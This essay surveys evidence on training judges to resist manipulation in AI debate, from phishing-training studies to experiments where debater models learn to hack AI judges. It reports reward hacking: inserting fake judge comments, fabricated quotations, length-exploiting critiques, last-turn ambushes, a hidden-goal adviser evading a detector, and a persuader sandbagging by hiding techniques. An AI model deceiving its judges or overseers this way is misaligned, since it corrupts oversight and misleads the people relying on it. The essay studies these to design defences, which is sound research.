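In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory lessons at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned staff to videos and a quiz, to the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or to no training until after the study. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study then received one phishing lure. The click rate was 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% among untrained staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lures that security staff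 had rated as hard beforehand fooled 15.0% of people, compared with 7.0% for easy ones.

Training looked nine or ten points more helpful against hard lures than against easy ones, which is a hopeful sign for the worst case. But the same company produced both the lessons and the lures, and Rozema and Davis warn that the lessons may have covered the specific clues in those lures. The control group was also small, with 462 people split across three difficulty levels. At the hospital, where the control group was more than eight times as large, training made almost no difference against the most effective lure.

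Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed records of 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees to see whether people learn from one lure to the next. People who had clicked one lure clicked the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points *more* likely to click next time.

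This effect was stronger when the two lures used similar tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. In the model that gave the upper estimate, it was 4.1 points for lures with no tactics in common and 11.1 points for lures with identical tactics. If the training page had taught people to recognise the tactic that had just fooled them, one would expect a weaker effect for similar lures. However, everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the effect of the page cannot be separated from that of the click in these records.

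### Evidence in favour of training

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results, in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who failed a phishing test had to finish a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the study had no untrained group to compare against, and the success rates of its 31 lures ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of lures could have produced some of the improvement.

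Ho and colleagues raise this objection to several earlier studies, including *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale*. In that study, Hillman, Harel and Toch sent three lures to staff at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees.

Interactive lessons may work better than pages of tips. Among hospital staff assigned to interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had not. This could be because conscientious people both finish lessons and avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues reasonably reply that people who finished the pages of tips did no better than those who closed them, which is hard to explain if conscientiousness alone caused the difference. But answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so the people who finished interactive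 lessons may have been more conscientious than those who finished the tips.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024) found a benefit from a training page in a later randomised experiment, in which 4,554 employees received three phishing lures over six weeks. Of those who gave their login details at least once, 7.9% of the control group did so all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the page. That is about ten people and one person, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

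Another group got no training page, only an email the next morning saying they had failed and would have to take a course if they failed again. They protected their login details about as well as the trained group did, and clicked on fewer lures. Offering chocolates for reporting lures did not help, and neither did making people who had failed twice take the training. Lain and colleagues conclude that the training worked mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

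There is only weak evidence that training also leads people to report suspicious emails, which can protect colleagues who have not opened them yet. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking a lure and seeing the page that followed raised reporting of the next lure by 0.8 percentage points. At the financial technology firm, 9.7% of trained staff and 8.9% of untrained staff reported the lure, which is not a significant difference.

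Reporting was useful even without a training effect. In the 15-month study, employees kept reporting at a steady rate, and about 10% of their reports arrived within five minutes of the email. A single early report can let a company remove an email from everyone's inbox, so a few alert employees can make up for many inattentive ones. Debate judges who work alone lack this protection, although an honest opponent can warn them in a similar way.

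Training also has drawbacks. CREST's *Phishing your staff* describes a laboratory study in which simulated phishing helped train people, but some forms of it harmed their wellbeing. It adds that fear of punishment can stop employees from reporting real incidents.

### How far the comparison with debate goes

An employee usually sees a phishing message while trying to get something else done, whereas a debate judge is paid to concentrate on the arguments. If phishing works mainly because people are distracted, as the results on reminders suggest, an attentive judge should make fewer mistakes from distraction and gain less from being reminded that deception exists.

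Judges would probably also take the lessons more seriously than the hospital's staff did. Staff completed only 24% of the hospital's training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Proofpoint, whose platform delivered the hospital's embedded training, argues in a blog post that the poor results were predictable from research on learning. Proofpoint sells such training, so it has an interest in blaming how employers use it. Lack of engagement can't be the whole explanation, because the compulsory lessons at the financial technology firm had no detectable effect either.

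Lain and colleagues placed warnings above some of the phishing emails in their 15-month study, which is the closest equivalent to an honest opponent in a debate. People who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 times for those who saw a longer one with specific reasons for suspicion. The groups were about the same size, so the warnings prevented roughly two-thirds of clicks, in the same experiment in which the training page did harm. But the researchers never put warnings on genuine emails, so people could safely obey every warning, whereas a debate judge will also hear false accusations.

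General distrust is also more useful at work than in a debate, because an employee who is unsure about an email can ignore it or ask a colleague. The hospital researchers counted only clicks on fake emails, so some of the 1.7-point gain could have come from people clicking on fewer links of any kind, and such general caution would not help a judge.

The greatest difference is that real criminals adapt their attacks, while the senders of these lures did not. The hospital took its lures from Proofpoint's library, and nobody rewrote them after seeing which ones still fooled trained staff. Lain and colleagues used emails suited to a whole company and left out spear phishing, in which the attacker writes for one person. By the standards of debate research, these were fixed attack sets, though more varied than most. The vacation lure, the most effective of ten, fooled almost a third of trained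 staff. An attacker who could test thousands of versions on those same people would probably find a more effective one.

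## Experiments in which the debater is trained against the judge

A model in training can learn what works on a particular target and do more of it, which the senders of those phishing lures did not do. In the experiments below, a model writes answers or arguments, a judge scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the judges were AI models, because the training requires thousands of verdicts. These judges usually stayed the same while the debater learned, much like a person who takes one course and then judges debates for months.

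### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the most thorough of these experiments (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging the solutions. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge. The researchers had the answers to all the problems but used them only to measure the results.

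In the single-player version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether her final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, Bob criticised her solution before the judge decided, and his reward was the remaining share. One model played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles.

Kenton and colleagues tracked Alice's reward, the accuracy of her answers, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

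MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If Alice then learns to disguise her mistakes so that the judge accepts 21 of the wrong solutions, the MCC drops to 0.25, while the judge's accuracy drops only from 84% to 72%. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking.

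When trained without Bob, Alice soon hacked the judge. Her reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from the absent Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

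With Bob as critic, the MCC stayed steady for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model with the known answers as its reward.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

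Debate therefore recovered 2.1 (45%) of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, which is only about two more correct answers per hundred. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued, because on questions without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

The experiment had only three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the known answers. The debate runs also used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning might explain part of the delay in hacking, though it explains the higher peak less easily.

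When the researchers trained the debater on a fifth of the problems, its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a debater that finds a judge's weakness on a few topics could exploit it on others.

### A weaker judge and a longer debate

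To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off its hidden reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly work out the answers itself. When Alice argued alone, she hacked this judge faster than the stronger one. The weaker judge was also much less reliable in debates with a single critique. When Alice could reply to Bob, her accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge and no reply. The extra round did not help the stronger judge.

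That is encouraging for human judges, who will often be unable to solve the problem themselves. But the extra round did not make the debaters more honest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the question. Alice answered in bold type and capitals and accused Bob in turn. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides of this exchange.

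The researchers also instructed the players to mislead the judge. At first Alice gave wrong answers on purpose, and once wrote that she was supposed to. After training, she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, presumably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. This was a mild test, since a model that had already learned to deceive might not stop so readily.

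### When the critic hacks the judge

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer ones, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict it.

Even with the limits, Bob nitpicked the wording of problems, and an instruction to confirm correct solutions did not change what he learned. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team says his proper role is like that of a lawyer who argues a case whatever its merits. The developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies do no direct harm if they make her more careful. The team still worries about his tactics, because a limit that stops him from shouting may also stop him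 from explaining a subtle mistake.

Alice's hacking makes the judge accept wrong answers, and Bob's makes it reject right ones. Teaching judges only to distrust polished solutions would protect them from Alice but leave them more exposed to Bob.

Wells and colleagues (2026) saw more hacking of this kind in a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained a Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic, again with a weaker judge, on easier problems that left it little to learn. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates with four turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The critic took longer to mislead a stronger judge. Each version of the experiment ran only once. Simultaneous closing statements would remove the advantage of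 speaking last without any training for the judge, but the critic might learn other tactics.

Careful reward design may not be enough to prevent misaligned incentives. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou report such incentives in another form of debate, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Whether the critic has to learn

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The group generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Rather than train the debaters, it then calculated what would happen if each side could choose, from a given number of entries, the one that did best with the judge.

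Choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. The reply also raised accuracy on visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing the critic's best entry instead of a random one did not detectably improve accuracy.

The two results may differ because ten or so attempts put much less pressure on the judge than a full training run. Choosing among solutions that are already written also cannot produce a trick that the model learns on one problem and repeats on the next, as Alice did with her fake comments. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both possibilities. Its main results cover only 28 problems.

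### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues wrote that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether hacking depends on this gap or just on the quality of the judge. If the gap matters most, even a well-trained judge will fall behind as debaters improve.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, with no critic, and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. For each of the 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training, then measured the share of wrong solutions that scored above it.

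The table shows results for the smaller model. AUC is the same measure of discernment as in the reanalysis of the inoculation games.

| Judge (parameters) | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
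| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

To compare judges that started from different error rates, Wang divided the increase in error rate that the model caused by the largest increase possible. For the best judge in the table, this is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 37%. Across the 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14).

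Judges with better average discernment were more resistant, which is a point in favour of training judges. But average discernment did not reliably predict resistance. The middle three rows of the AUC column are close, yet the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted ranged from 47% to 86%. The Llama and OLMo judges looked almost identical before training and differed by 13 points afterwards. Even the most discerning judge accepted nearly half the wrong solutions.

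The pace of hacking is harder to explain. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the model, and in the other 4.9 times. If a large gap protected the judge, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but the model reached the halfway mark in fooling it 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the gap explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model. Wang therefore leaves the question in the title open.

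Simple errors were sometimes enough to hack the judge. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model got every step right until the end, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. Training against the judge did not detectably improve accuracy on new problems in any of the 12 combinations, but accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang instead rewarded the larger model for correct answers.

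### Adversaries tested on people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to the choices people made in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to steer the network's choices, and finally tested the adversary on human players.

The adversary succeeded in all three tasks: choosing repeatedly between options that sometimes gave a reward, holding back a response, and taking part in a social exchange. In the choice task, the program fetched the reward information before every choice, so the adversary could respond to what the player had done so far. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli and Nock worked, presented the study as a reason for organisations to learn about the risks of such technology.

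None of these tasks involved an argument, and nobody taught the players to resist. The study is relevant to debate because the adversary trained on a substitute for the players, as debaters mostly would with judges under the 2018 proposal.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied a situation closer to a judge's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They reported that this training made the models better at convincing people but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

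That result is weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the system that scored the story answers was never given the story. The model in training was given only the opening, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, the hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%.

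They re-ran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the part with human raters. They also do not dispute that training for approval can reward deception. The original study now provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, but it shows the danger of a judge who cannot check anything. The judges at New York University could not read the stories either, but they had verified quotations and an opposing debater.

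### Training the judge as well

Most of these judges were not trained to resist the debater. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues tried a form of feedback training in which they fixed Alice's solutions and rewarded Bob for correctly judging them right or wrong. Bob became reasonably good at this, even on new problems. But the solutions came from a model that had never tried to fool him, so he was trained only on a fixed set of attacks.

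They then rewarded Bob for convincing the original judge of the truth, which meant defending Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong. Bob improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that it rarely changed its verdict. This is a problem for the hope that an honest debater can protect the judge by exposing a trick. Training might help more if it taught judges to recognise valid corrections.

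A 2023 research agenda from Anthropic proposed training the judge against a fixed population of debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael first trained a judge to give well-calibrated probabilities, then trained debaters to win debates it judged. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Michael also presented this result in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. It shows that a trained judge can withstand some pressure from debaters, but not how much the judge's training contributed.

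Wang cites three studies of judges hardened against attack, and their findings are mixed. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found short strings of text that reversed a judge's verdict. After they hardened the judge, the sudden rises in false acceptances did not return when a model trained against it. This is better evidence than a test on old attacks, because the model could look for new weaknesses. However, such strings are a crude attack, whereas Wang's models won with fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes.

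Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with models that check mathematical answers. More accurate checkers could still be hacked during reinforcement learning, especially those that had been trained further. The extra training reduced their average error but apparently did not improve the worst case, and may have made it worse.

Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks without checkable answers, using either judges that reason before giving a verdict or judges that do not. Models easily hacked the judges that did not reason. Models trained with reasoning judges did well with a separate, stronger judge, but partly by producing answers that fooled this judge too. An experimenter who relied on the stronger judge would have mistaken some of the hacking for progress.

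Machine learning researchers have learned from such cases to trust a defence only after a determined attacker who knows about it has tried to defeat it.

### From AI judges to people

Wang's models used up 30% of the judges' room for error after about 800 to 3,200 verdicts, or roughly 13 to 49 training steps of 64 verdicts each. A hundred people could supply 3,200 verdicts by judging 32 solutions each. A debater would probably learn more slowly from human verdicts, since people disagree and often give a plain yes or no, while Wang's judges gave a finely graded score. A debate also takes much longer to read than a school arithmetic solution.

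A debater trained against a substitute for the human judge needs fewer human verdicts, but some of what it learns will not work on people. Wang showed a judge from one family wrong solutions that had fooled judges from another. Solutions that had fooled the weakest judge hardly ever fooled the new one, but those that had fooled stronger judges sometimes did. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* similarly reports that image changes designed to confuse a machine also affected people's perception, but much less.

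The differences between human judges offer some protection against manipulation. A debater trained against a frozen AI judge can specialise in that judge's weaknesses, but one that faces a different person each time gains most from arguments that work on nearly everyone, such as those that exploit a common bias.

People also remember earlier debates. The DeepMind judge read each solution as if it were the first, but a person who had seen twenty solutions containing comments written in the judge's name would probably become suspicious. A wrong sum at the end of a tidy solution would be much harder to notice, because the solution looks like any other until someone adds up the numbers.

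## How repeated retraining of judges could be tested

In most of those experiments, the debater kept learning while the judge stayed the same. Developers could instead retrain the judge each time the debater finds a new way to win. None of the studies so far tried this with people, but researchers have proposed it.

### Training in rounds

Tom Davidson, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described one such scheme in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). He compares it to searching software for weaknesses and then patching them. Each round has four steps:

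- Researchers train a "persuader" model to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false. It earns its reward even if it manipulates them.
- An "analyser" model studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques, clearly enough for a person to check whether a text uses them.
- The researchers teach these techniques to the people who oversee AI systems, and train narrow "detector" models to flag them.
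- The persuader trains again, this time against people who have the detector's help, which gives it a reason to look for techniques they do not know.

The rounds continue until the persuader stops finding new techniques. It stays in a secure test environment, and the company deploys only models that never had the persuader's training. If a deployed model develops a manipulative technique, the detector has probably already been trained on it.

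That last safeguard fits debate poorly because developers reward debaters for winning, which trains them on the judge's verdicts. The judges would stay ahead of the debaters only if the test persuaders searched harder for the judges' weaknesses than the debaters do.

The easy version of the scheme uses claims about science or history and recruits online workers to judge them. Davidson thinks it would be more useful to test the people who actually oversee the AI, on claims like those they meet at work, preferably without telling them when to expect deception. He also expects that once detectors treat some style of argument as a sign of truth, persuaders will use it whenever they can, and those defending falsehoods will imitate it, as the selective quotation from the ship's log did.

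Michael and colleagues proposed something similar for debate itself. Skilled judges without expert knowledge would receive calibration training and continuous feedback, and their verdicts would be used to train an AI judge. Debaters would then practise against the AI judge, while people kept supplying verdicts on new subjects and on the debaters' latest arguments. People would also train on questions that exploit their biases, and would attack the system by taking over as debaters or judges.

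New human verdicts correct the AI judge only where people are harder to fool than it is. If a debater finds a trick that works on both, training on each batch of human verdicts reinforces the AI judge's tendency to accept it. Developers therefore need some debates with known answers in every round, and a way to retrain the people as well as the model.

### Whether training can keep up

Human experiments are far slower than Wang's, in which the models needed only a few dozen training steps to start exploiting a judge. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from first pilots to final results. Davidson acknowledges that a cautious company with a three-month lead over its competitors might not have time for his scheme. He replies that the company could build the tests into its overseers' normal work, so that most of the extra work is needed only once.

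Developers decide when the debaters train, so they can pause that training until the judges have caught up. A hospital has no such control over the criminals its staff are trained to resist. Whether retraining the judges costs too much then depends on how many rounds they need.

Detectors could also take over some of the work, since a company can update a model faster than it can train its staff. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple detector with 120 people, who made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest after talking to an AI adviser. When the adviser had a hidden goal, it achieved that goal 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when the detector, a weaker model, read the conversation and sent the person private warnings. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest adviser, partly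 because the detector sometimes mistook a fair discussion of two job candidates for manipulation. The benefit is large and the drawback modest, but nobody retrained the adviser to get past the detector, so the experiment covers less than one full round.

A judge's resistance may also change what the persuader learns. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's beliefs came to use more false information and misrepresentation, especially when the receiver was harder to persuade. In a debate this might be an improvement, because an honest opponent can refute a plain falsehood more easily than a misleading selection of true facts. But without an opponent to reply, a more resistant judge could face more lies.

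### Dangerous knowledge

A list of techniques that reliably manipulate people would be valuable to fraudsters, propagandists and advertisers. Critics of Davidson's scheme have compared it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. They point out that researchers can hardly train the public to resist a technique without revealing it, and that other AI systems could learn it from what people write about it. Some add that the world might be better off if these techniques stayed unknown.

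Davidson lists leaks as a disadvantage, and his secure environment is meant to reduce the risk. The environment can contain the persuader but not the people who have taken the course. Trainers could limit what a leak reveals by teaching weakened examples, as inoculation does, and by keeping the success rates secret, as Spampatti and colleagues did with their climate tweets.

Another reply is that people have deceived one another for as long as they have had language, so evolution has probably given them some resistance to any trick a person could think of. If so, the most dangerous techniques would take superhuman skill to use, and an ordinary fraudster would gain little from reading about them. But another AI system might gain a great deal, and judges would still be at risk because their opponents would have that skill.

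Critics have also asked what happens on philosophical questions, where nobody has a list of true and false statements to train on. Manipulation there might take forms that never appear in a debate about science. Good habits learned on questions with known answers might carry over, but this kind of transfer is a problem for all feedback training.

### An experiment with adaptive attackers

Researchers could run a single round before paying for many, to test whether training still works after an attacker adapts to it. They would randomly assign people to a course on manipulative arguments or to a placebo task of the same length, such as a course on the history of public speaking. Both groups would practise with the debate software and be told that each debater is trying to win, so that the groups differ only in what the course taught.

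Every judge would then read a debate on a question with a known answer, in which a dishonest debater (the attacker) argues against an honest one who can reply. The attackers would all start as copies of one model that had practised on untrained people. The researchers would leave half of them unchanged and re-optimise the other half using verdicts from judges in the same arm as those they will later face. Some attackers would therefore adapt to trained judges and others to placebo judges.

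The placebo judges need adaptive attackers too, because any attacker is likely to improve with practice. Suppose trained judges are wrong 30% of the time before the attackers adapt and 45% afterwards. If the placebo judges' error rate stays at 40%, the course has made judges easier to exploit. If it rises to 60%, the course still prevents 15 errors in every hundred debates. Both groups of attackers should therefore get the same number of practice verdicts.

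The honest debaters should also train for as long as the attackers do. If the honest side stayed fixed, as the critic did in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, the judges could look more vulnerable than they would be in a real debate.

These invented results show a course that works only on the attacks it was designed for:

| | Error against fixed attackers | Error against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
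| Placebo judges | 40% | 45% |
| Trained judges | 30% | 45% |
| Gain from training | 10 points | 0 points |

Without the right-hand column, the researchers would report that the course prevents a quarter of all errors.

The course should also leave some techniques out. If it covers three of six, the researchers can check whether judges improve on the other three. A weak result might only mean that those three are harder to resist, so half of the trained judges could learn one set of three and half the other, so that every technique is familiar to some judges and new to others. This part of the experiment works best with fixed attackers, because adaptive ones would soon abandon techniques that stopped working.

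### Scoring attacks on new judges

The arguments that do best in practice owe part of their success to luck, as do the most deceptive headlines. Suppose an attacker tries 50 arguments on 20 judges each, and every argument has a true success rate of 30%. The argument that fools the most judges will, on average, fool about 11 of its 20, or 54%. On a new group of judges, the same argument will fool 30% on average.

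The researchers should therefore let the attacker choose its arguments on one group of judges and measure the error rate on a second group that took the same course. Each person in the second group should judge only one debate, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, so that nothing they noticed in an earlier debate can affect their verdict.

The first group could be expensive. An attacker that needs 3,200 verdicts, as some of Wang's did, would require 160 people judging 20 debates each. Researchers could save money by training the attacker mostly on a model that predicts each arm's verdicts. But an attack that worked on the model might fail on people, which would make the course look more protective than it is.

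### What to measure

The experiment should report at least four outcomes:

- the average error rate over all the debates with manipulation;
- the error rate for the technique that fools the most judges;
- the error rate in debates without manipulation, including some where the dishonest side falsely accuses the honest one of a trick;
- the attacker's search cost, meaning the number of verdicts it needs to find an argument that fools, say, half of a new group.

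The worst technique may differ between trained and placebo judges, so the researchers should identify it separately for each, using the first group of judges. The debates without manipulation would show whether the course had only made people suspicious of persuasive speakers.

The number of attempts an attacker needs can show a benefit that error rates don't. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports this measure for people who tried to make language models follow instructions the models should ignore, and who could revise their attacks after each failure. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, averaging 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against a version with additional training, averaging 52. That comes to about 91 attempts per success for the original model and 448 for the version with more training. If training had a similar effect on judges, it could be worthwhile even if a persistent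 attacker always won eventually, provided that real attackers get few attempts.

### How many judges it would take

To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many judges in each arm:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level: (1.96 + 0.84)². For a fall in error from 40% to 30%, the formula gives

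n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 353

or about 360 with a small allowance for unusable answers. That is enough to show that a course works against one kind of attacker.

To show that the course works less well against adaptive attackers, the researchers have to compare two gains, each the difference between two error rates. All four rates are uncertain, so the sum in the brackets roughly doubles, to 0.90. To detect a 10-point difference between the gains, the experiment therefore needs about 700 judges in each of the four cells, or 2,800 in all. With the error rates in the invented table, it needs about 740 per cell. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many judges.

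An experiment with 360 judges per cell would detect such a difference only about half the time. If it missed the difference, the researchers might report that training worked equally well against both kinds of attacker, when they had tested too few judges to tell.

Even 2,800 may be too few if many judges read the same debate. If ten people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 4,000. Using more debates with fewer judges each would reduce it. Each cell also needs several separately trained attackers, because otherwise one unusually successful training run could decide the result.

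The other outcomes also affect how many judges are needed. With 700 judges spread evenly over six techniques, the error rate for each technique is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30% on debates without manipulation would take another 290 judges per arm.

A much smaller pilot, with about a hundred judges, could show whether the attackers improve at all with the planned number of practice verdicts. If they don't, the large experiment would amount to testing fixed attackers twice. UK AISI has asked for small trials like this to improve the design of human experiments on AI oversight.

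### Several rounds

To test Davidson's full scheme, researchers would teach the judges the techniques that beat them, let the attackers adapt again, and repeat. They should measure error twice in each round, once after the judges' training and once after the attackers' response. These figures, also invented, compare two courses:

| Round | Course A, after training | Course A, after attackers adapt | Course B, after training | Course B, after attackers adapt |
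|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% | 26% | 34% |

Both courses seem to help judges right after each lesson. But attackers recover almost completely each time with course A and recover less each time with course B, so only course B gives a reason to run a fourth round.

Each new round should also include manipulative techniques from earlier rounds, because judges forget what they have learned and an attacker that has stopped using flattery could return to it two rounds later. If judges make more errors on old techniques as they learn new ones, retraining may be cycling them through the same weaknesses without making them more resistant overall.

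### Why the result is only a lower bound

Even after several rounds, the experiment can measure only how susceptible judges are to the most misleading argument its attackers found. Apart from sampling error, worst-case susceptibility must be at least that high, and a stronger attacker can show that it is much higher. Suppose one argument in 10,000 would fool a trained judge. An attacker that tests 1,000 arguments at random has a 90% chance of finding none, and the researchers might conclude that the retraining had worked. An attacker that tests 50,000 has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one.

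The attackers may also miss some manipulative techniques. Davidson warns that some techniques may work only in a particular setting, such as a review of code in an unfamiliar programming language, and that a model can mislead people by leaving things out, which searching its individual statements would not reveal.

Finally, a persuader might fail on purpose by holding back its best techniques, which Davidson calls sandbagging. It would have a reason to do this if it had goals of its own and realised that the researchers would use its successes to train judges. Davidson's rounds end when the persuader stops finding new techniques, but they would also end if it was still finding them and hiding them.
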